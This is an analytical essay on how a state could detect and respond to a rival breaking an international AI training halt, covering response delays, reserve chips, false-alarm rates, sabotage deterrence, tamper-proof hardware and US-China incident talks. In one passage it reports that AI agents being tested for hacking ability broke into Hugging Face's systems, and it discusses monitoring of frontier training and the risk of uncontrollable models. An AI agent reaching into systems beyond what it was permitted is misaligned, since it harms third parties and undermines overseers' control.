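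*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a strict version of such a procedure, which OpenAI has for its own models. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. B's government could also decide in advance what to do when it is unsure, for example by starting preparations if A hasn't explained the evidence within a week. It should be more careful about resuming training automatically, because a race would be harder to undo than a mistaken pause at OpenAI, which can be reversed in an afternoon.

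Defensive work can also begin on suspicion, because repairing a computer network is worthwhile even if the alarm turns out to be false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. B might have to defend against similar attacks, and it could use the models it already has to look for such flaws in its power grid, banks and military networks. It would have 70 days before A finished training if it started on day 30, and 99 days if detection came on day 1.

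It is hard to say how much B could repair in that time. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* doubts that defence would be enough. It expects that AI will be able to attack important systems before anyone has secured all of them, and that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. The paper's argument is about superintelligence, and B's defences would probably do better against a model only a few months ahead.

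B can also start preparing its chips while its officials are still examining the evidence. The original example assumed that everything was ready, but suppose preparation takes 60 days. If B starts preparing only after deciding to respond, its run starts on day 134. If it starts preparing on day 30, the chips are ready on day 90, and B saves 44 days. If the alarm turns out to be false, B will have disrupted the chips' other work for 60 days and may have alarmed its rival.

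### Reserve capacity

The simplest way to shorten the preparation is to keep chips in reserve. At the price the MIRI researchers give for 2025, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A great power can afford that, though finance ministries dislike paying for idle equipment.

A reserve of computing power can stay in commercial use until an emergency. Epoch AI observes that the leading AI laboratories aren't using much of the world's AI computing power. Other companies use it for their own products or rent it out. B's government could sign contracts in advance that let it take over some of these companies' chips in an emergency, much as governments arrange to requisition merchant ships. Customers would lose service at short notice, so B's leaders might hesitate to use the contracts on weak evidence.

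How much reserve computing power B needs depends on how soon it responds. If B responds on day 74, it needs 3.8 times the computing power of A's run to finish at the same time as A, or 1.8 times to finish no more than 30 days later. If B responds on day 8, it needs 1.1 times to finish at the same time. A fixed reserve also becomes less sufficient as A buys more and better chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI, so B would have to keep adding to its reserve unless the agreement also limited what each side could buy.

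To be useful, a reserve of AI chips would also need software that works on those particular chips, prepared data, and engineers who have practised together. In 1961 the Pacific testing organisation likewise had to reassemble its people as well as its equipment. Some proposed agreements would let B rehearse. The MIRI draft, for example, would allow supervised runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, which 100,000 H100 chips could finish in under six hours at half their rated speed. Such a short rehearsal would show whether the chips and the network work together, but not whether they could keep going for a hundred days.

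Reserves of spare chips and trained crews would also help A, by letting it start a violation sooner and on a larger scale. When both sides keep reserves, B gains only if its reserve saves it more time than A's saves A.

### OpenAI's halted training

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a rare public account of stopping and restarting large-scale AI training. AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and then examined each job before letting it resume.

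OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, tests, other research and product work continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

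OpenAI already had the chips, electricity and staff, but the interruption still caused what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The job-by-job clearance suggests a restart can be gradual even when one organisation controls everything. B might resume some training within days but wait weeks for the rest.

The example is weaker evidence of how fast B could move in an emergency. OpenAI delayed its restart to build stronger safeguards, and it might have restarted much sooner if a rival government had been racing ahead. It also never fully stopped, so its engineers stayed in practice, whereas B's might have gone years without a large run. It isn't clear how far the largest run had got before the halt, since OpenAI called it "planned" in mid-August and wrote of having "restarted" it two weeks later. Reinforcement learning also begins with an existing model, while B might have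 to train one from scratch.

### Violations that one training run can't match

Instead of training a new model, A could use its chips to run thousands of copies of an existing one as AI researchers. A could then start using their results in the first week rather than waiting until day 100, so even a prompt warning would come after A had gained some of the benefit.

The use of AI agents in research is growing quickly. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. A 74-day delay contains about 53 working days, so at the August rate each of A's researchers would get about 160 agent-days of help. However, OpenAI's figure measures only running time, and an agent's day may be worth much less than a researcher's.

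B could start its own agents as soon as it decided to respond, without waiting for a training run. If it made progress at the same speed as A, it would stay 74 days behind. If it could do research twice as fast, it would catch up on day 148. Twice as many chips might not double the speed, since some experiments take a fixed time and researchers have to decide what to try next. B would also probably not detect the work within 30 days, because chips that run existing models for research look much like chips that run them for customers, and A may not have to tamper with anything.

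A different problem arises if A finishes training and copies the model before B notices. Suppose B finds the tampering on day 110. If B again takes 44 days to confirm it and decide how to respond, B starts its run on day 154 and finishes 154 days behind A. By then A may have repaired the seals and invited the inspectors back. A could also offer to delete the model, but B would have no way to check that A had deleted every copy.

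The agreement would also have to change once someone had trained a dangerous model. Governments would then have to control the use of chips as well as training, with more invasive inspections, which is why the MIRI researchers want a halt before that point. B still benefits from finding out late, because it can strengthen its defences, change its own plans and try to steal the model.

The agreement may have taken away B's means of responding. The MIRI researchers considered requiring countries to dismantle their AI chips and chip factories. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and they admit that this might make a breakout too quick for others to stop.

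Dismantling protects B as long as A dismantles its chips too. If A has hidden 100,000 chips, it can start its 100-day run at once. Even if B needs only two years to replace its chips, well below MIRI's estimate for a whole industry, it finishes more than two years behind A. Schelling's warning about cheating after deep disarmament would apply here.

Locked chips fall in between, and the result depends on who can unlock them. If both governments have to approve the unlocking, A can block B's response by refusing. If B can unlock its chips alone, A can unlock its own too, but B's inspectors may see it happen. B should therefore insist on a lock that either owner can open without the other's consent but not in secret, and it should keep its chips on its own territory. A lock that took 60 days to remove would leave B 134 days behind in the original example.

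### When matching adds to the danger

If both states stopped training because they feared losing control of AI, B may be as reluctant to match A as the United States was to rebuild its germ weapons. A second training run would also add to that danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried run has a 10% chance of producing a system its makers can't control. Nobody knows the real number. If A runs alone, the risk is 10%. If B matches A and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one run goes wrong is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If A speeds up because B is racing, and the risk of each run rises to 15%, that chance rises to about 28%.

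Treating the two runs as independent may overstate the risk that B's run adds. If both sides use similar methods, both runs might succeed or fail for the same reasons, and B's run would then add less than nine percentage points to the risk. But it would hardly ever reduce the risk. A missile B builds in response to A's can at least deter A from firing, but if A's model escapes A's control, B's new model helps only if B can control it and use it for defence.

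Matching A may still be worth the added risk if B expects A to keep control of its model and use it to dominate B. B's officials will probably disagree about this, and they may not settle it in the 14 days allowed for a decision.

B could also respond without training a stronger model. If the agreement restricted how each side used its existing models, B could lift those restrictions to improve its defences. It could also prepare a training run and offer not to start it if A stopped. Such an offer is most useful while A's run is unfinished, which gives B another reason to want early detection. B would still need inspectors to confirm that A had stopped.

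If B does race, precautions will slow it down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, though the amount varies a lot. If B's whole run had the same overhead, it would take 120 days instead of 100, and B would finish 94 days behind. To narrow the gap, B's leaders might be tempted to skip the monitoring and save 20 days, which would make the run more dangerous.

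### What proposed agreements provide for after a violation

The MIRI draft is one of the few published proposals with treaty language on AI violations. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a violator would have to misuse a monitored site or hide a much larger cluster.

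Under one of the draft's definitions, if a state develops AI without permission and breaks the limits, the others may assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. This would shorten the time B needs to confirm a violation, because B would have to prove what A had done but not why. The parties would also commit to a procedure for settling disputes, so that misunderstandings don't lead to unnecessary "Protective Actions".

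The MIRI researchers expect enforcement to start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, countries could disrupt or slow the dangerous work by other means, possibly including sabotage. The researchers are optimistic that good verification and political will could stop "rogue states" even if AI chips still existed.

That confidence is more reasonable when the violator is a weak country than when it is one of the coalition's two leaders. Washington and Beijing together could put great pressure on a third country. If one of them cheated, the coalition would lose half its leadership, and the other would again face the problem of peer rivals. The researchers still have good reason to worry about third countries, because they estimate that a US-Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only until the next closest competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years.

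Harack and colleagues study how to verify several kinds of AI agreement. The closest they come to a plan for responding to a detected violation is an agreement in which states prepare to detect and respond to AI emergencies. They judge that states couldn't yet verify a system for detecting and responding to emergencies in computing, and rate it only "maybe" after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about verifying rules on computation in data centres, so states may be able to detect a violation before they can verify one another's preparations for dealing with it.

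Daley's proposal suits peer rivals better. The United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. They would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. His examples of consequences are closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets. A could endure either, but B could suspend market access without anyone's permission.

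Daley's agreement doesn't stop either side from training. B would still have working clusters, practised engineers and up-to-date models when the warning came, so it could respond quickly. By the same reasoning, a strict halt would make the warning more valuable to B but slow its response, unless the agreement also let B keep the means to resume.

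## Whether rivals would accept mutual warning and stay calm under it

So far we have assumed that A and B let each other's inspectors in. Persuading them to allow inspections may be harder than carrying them out. Even once the monitoring works, a false alarm could start the race that both governments wanted to avoid.

### Who would want to be warned

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, published a detailed case for mutual warning in August 2026. The agreement he proposes would not limit the size of training runs, and a large run would be illegal only if its owner failed to declare it in advance or refused monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical office under joint control would compare narrow extracts from those records with chip inventories and ask for access if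 something didn't match.

He thinks this bargain is plausible if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each must also expect to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up than it could gain by hiding its own work. If a large lead would last, the state that expects to hold it has no reason to join, though its rival would be glad to.

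A rough calculation suggests where the bargain breaks down. Suppose one side will soon make a surprising advance, and A thinks there is a probability *w* that it will be A. If both sides keep their work secret, A gains *G* when it surprises B and loses *C* when B surprises it. If both sides get warning, assume that neither gains or loses anything. A then prefers warning when (1 − *w*)*C* > *wG*, which is the same as

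*w* < *C*/(*C* + *G*).

If a surprise harms the victim twice as much as it benefits the other side, A should sign as long as it thinks its chance of being ahead is below two-thirds.

A lasting lead makes both *G* and *C* larger, so it doesn't necessarily change the threshold. Two evenly matched rivals might want warning even if they thought the race would be decisive, because each would fear losing it. Daley's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary when nobody can tell who will win. Confidence is a bigger obstacle to mutual warning. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 70%, both refuse warning, although they can't both be right.

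American officials sound confident at the moment. Donald Trump told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails, "But I don't wanna put us in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. Mutual warning is a hard bargain to strike between a confident leader and a follower that hopes to catch up. But Chinese open models trail American ones by months, so Washington has less reason for confidence than the gap in chips suggests.

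Daley's other limit is that a warning must come before A has trained and copied its model, so monitoring must take place inside a working data centre and produce reports during the training run.

### What else the inspectors learn

Daley's explanation of why arms control is so rare comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, and the rival has to be able to show that much without exposing weaknesses the other could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the first state needs to see more than its rival can safely show, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer restraint. The problem is worst when checking compliance requires entering buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

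A single cluster in a large data centre may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and a military programme. To check whether a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job looks like. The answers would also reveal which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

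Monitors in data centres would also reveal how quickly a state could mobilise its chips. In the formal models, A decides whether to cheat partly by guessing B's response delay, and monitors in B's data centres would let A estimate it. B should be happy for A to know this if it has a trained crew and chips ready, but if B would need five months to get organised, A would learn that from every inspection.

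Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how much civilian industry depends on it. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the plant around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, though Daley points out that governments also quarrelled over export controls and biodefence. Daley places AI somewhere between silos and fermenters, because the buildings are easy to recognise but the work inside them is not.

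Better analysis of the monitoring data won't necessarily help. A series of harmless-looking attestations might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's chips are. B could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers, and could keep everything until it had a better AI model to analyse it. A would naturally respond by handing over less, which would leave B less sure that A is complying, so B would ask for more. Daley's main claim is that this loop can make agreement harder as the monitoring improves.

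Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that A can check for itself what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks. Daley concedes that doing the same across a whole agreement, against a hostile state, is still conjecture.

Seals and tamper sensors reveal less than usage logs. A seal shows whether somebody opened the casing, but not what the chip was computing. Both sides might therefore accept an agreement that covered only whether the safeguards were intact. Inspectors would still learn where the chips are and how many there are, which is most of what an air force would want to know to attack them.

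### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the superpowers were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors a year and three of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three tremor sites at random have a 40% chance of visiting at least one test site. Seven visits raise the chance to 75%. This calculation doesn't settle whether a 40% chance is enough.

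Daley uses the dispute to illustrate Nancy Gallagher's argument, in her history of nuclear verification, that politicians decide what counts as "adequate". Scientists can narrow the range by measuring how often instruments fail and how much evasion costs, but someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and a treaty's opponents can use genuine uncertainty to defeat it. Decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, was a real technique. Opponents of the ban assumed the geology and engineering that would best suit a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of decoupling and the consequences for a government that got caught. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

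Daley expects the same fight over AI. Negotiators will have to decide how large a hidden run monitors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. They will also have to agree how to add up a run that A has spread over several sites. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will be what he calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

Negotiators of an agreement meant to provide warning can at least calculate how quickly it must detect a rival's run. If B has as much computing power as A and can tolerate finishing 30 days behind, it must start its own run within 30 days of A's. If confirmation and a decision take three weeks, about nine days remain for detection. But B's officials may not agree that a 30-day delay is tolerable, and engineering can't resolve that disagreement.

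Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring equipment together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about the cheater and publishing the margins of error. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the comprehensive test ban. That work took two decades, and Daley says an AI version would need much shorter cycles.

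### The case for preventing violations outright

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that detecting violations is not enough, because AI might do so much harm that a penalty afterwards would be pointless. They want safeguards that prevent violations as well as deter them.

They also doubt that inspectors could keep up. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace on the chip. Nuclear agencies time their visits by a state's breakout time, but AI inspectors couldn't, because new AI abilities sometimes arrive unexpectedly and researchers poorly understand how computation relates to performance. This unpredictability also counts against warning, because B can't know how much lead time it has if nobody can predict what A's next run will produce.

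Their answer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which Ammann helped to design. Its second processor would block any instruction that belonged to a forbidden run, working on the chip itself without reporting to a foreign government. The chip would sit in a secure enclosure and disable itself if anyone tried to open it. An agreed number of parties would have to approve any change to the rules. If all this worked, the problem of secrets would shrink, and B would hardly need to respond to anything.

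As evidence that it could work, they point out that similar enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for more than twenty years. Those devices mostly guard keys against thieves, who have limited money and risk arrest, while a great power can work on the chips in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the security problems of such hardware as severe and unsolved, and Ansari found no working prototype of the on-chip counting the design would need. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the design to be public so that both sides can check it, but this would also let A's engineers study it.

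The difficulty remains with self-disabling chips, because A loses only one chip with each failed attack. If A ruins 500 out of 100,000 while learning how to open them, the loss is smaller than the thousand ordinary faults a year assumed earlier for a stock of that size. Once A has a working method, it can open the rest, while B may feel safe because it believes the chips can't be used to break the rules. A lock that fails without B knowing is worse for B than no lock, since without one B would at least be watching.

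Prevention is still useful if it slows the attacker down. Suppose opening a chip without triggering the enclosure takes an hour of skilled work. A hundred technicians working eight hours a day would need 25 days to open 20,000 chips, and a sensor might go off during that time, before the training run begins. A lock that A can eventually break is therefore most useful when combined with an alarm. A chip that disables itself can serve as that alarm, because it goes silent and B can count the silent chips.

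Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse are right that warning comes too late if the first forbidden model would give A a decisive lead at once. That would be a reason to build such a lock, and perhaps not to sign an agreement until one exists, but it doesn't make the lock easier to build.

### Alarms that are real half the time

Suppose A has a 5% chance of cheating in any year. B's monitors catch 90% of violations but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when A doesn't cheat. In 10,000 such years, A would cheat in 500, and the monitors would catch it in 450 of them. The other 9,500 years would produce 475 false alarms. So 450 of the 925 alarms, or 49%, would be real.

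The result depends heavily on how likely A was to cheat in the first place.

| Yearly chance that A cheats | Alarms that are real, with false alarms in 5% of honest years | With false alarms in 1% of honest years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |

The more trustworthy A is, the less likely an alarm is to mean that A has cheated. The table also shows why intelligent officials could disagree about the same broken seal. An official who thinks A cheats one year in five will be 82% sure that A has cheated, while a colleague who thinks A cheats once in a century will be 15% sure. Roberts described two camps in Washington that read every alleged Soviet breach in opposite ways, and neither camp needed to be foolish or dishonest to do so.

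A watches B too, which doubles the number of false alarms. If neither side ever cheats and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agreement that either side would leave at the first alarm would probably not last the decade.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it has the same error rates, an alarm that passes both checks is real 94% of the time. But B would then catch 81% of violations instead of 90%, and the second check would take days while A continued training. If both checks rely on the same faulty batch of sensors, the second makes B more confident but no more accurate.

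Suppose the alarm is false, but B starts a training run in response. A's inspectors see B remove its chips from safeguards. A knows it has done nothing, so B's breach looks unprovoked and its accusation looks invented. A then starts its own run, which convinces the officials in B who had doubted the original evidence. Within a few weeks both countries are racing, and each has good evidence that the other started it.

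B can lower this risk by announcing what it is doing and why, under a clause that lets a party suspend its obligations for a fixed period. It can also choose a response that suits the strength of the evidence. Let *F* be the harm done by responding to a false alarm and *M* the harm avoided by responding to a real one. Responding is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

*F*/(*F* + *M*).

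For repairs to B's own networks, *F* might be a twentieth of *M*. The threshold is then about 5%, so B should begin repairs on almost any alarm. If resuming training does as much harm after a false alarm as it prevents after a real one, the threshold is 50%. If it does three times as much harm, B should wait until it is 75% sure the alarm is real.

### Sabotage

B might try to stop A's run instead of matching it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on that possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, a state that seeks sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and in the extreme case they might bomb data centres. Hendrycks,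 Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are already exposed enough to make this threat credible. To make deterrence safer, they propose that states spell out the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities.

Sabotage restores the balance by delaying A. B doesn't have to risk a second hurried run, and the attack takes few chips. In the example where B finished 74 days behind, an attack that delayed A by 60 days would cut the gap to 14. Sabotage would appeal most to the side with less computing power. China would have needed about two years to repeat an American run, so it could hardly respond with a run of its own, but it might be able to damage the American one.

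Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work. Nuclear deterrence concerned an attack everybody would notice and a reply few people doubted. An AI project is much harder to observe and has no obvious point at which permitted progress becomes a bid for dominance. The saboteur also can't be sure that the attack will work or how long the delay will last. A defender of the theory could answer that a state may hesitate even if sabotage is only likely to work, and that governments lived with vague nuclear red lines too. But the state can spread its chips out, disconnect them from outside networks and keep copies of a half-trained model, so one successful attack might not delay it for long.

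False alarms are the larger worry. If B attacked every time its monitors raised an alarm that was 49% likely to be real, about half its attacks would hit an innocent rival. A nuclear power attacked for something it hadn't done would have strong reason to retaliate. If the harm from attacking by mistake were nine times the harm avoided by attacking correctly, B would need to be 90% sure to justify attacking, and it could hardly be that sure before the inspectors had finished. Covert sabotage by B could also cause false alarms, because it makes chips fail and attestations stop. B's own monitors may not have been told about the operation and could report the damage as tampering by A.

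An early warning could also prompt an open attack, the danger that *Demonstrating Restraint* modelled. The inspectors' list of sites would double as a list of targets, so a government that feared sabotage would be reluctant to supply it.

Daley's leader has no reason to accept monitoring if it could otherwise race ahead undisturbed. But the threat of attack might sometimes give it one. If a nervous rival has to guess at what is happening, it may attack on that guess, so the leader has something to gain by letting the rival look.

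### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than Daley proposes. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, they announced regular talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and schedules the next meeting "by November", while the Chinese one schedules it "in November". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote just before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

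Neither announcement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger might be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

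A channel of this kind can't detect tampering, but it could help with false alarms. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive systems in the other, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. In a mild case that has already occurred, researchers with roots in California reported in October that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times. That may well be true, but outsiders have to rely mainly on Tencent's own account.

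Suppose that in the earlier example, A can explain 80% of false alarms within a week, but can also falsely explain away 20% of real ones. Of the 925 alarms in 10,000 years, 95 false ones and 360 real ones would remain unexplained. An unexplained alarm would then be real 79% of the time, compared with 49% for alarms overall, but B would wrongly dismiss 90 real violations. Letting A explain alarms looks worthwhile if B continues repairing its networks and preparing its chips during that week.

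By mid-November there was little sign that the channel could do this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

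Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This is the closest these talks have come to a US-Chinese limit on AI, and it so far has no verification.

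On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the formal dialogue as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of that meeting by early December, or said that the channel was open. The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
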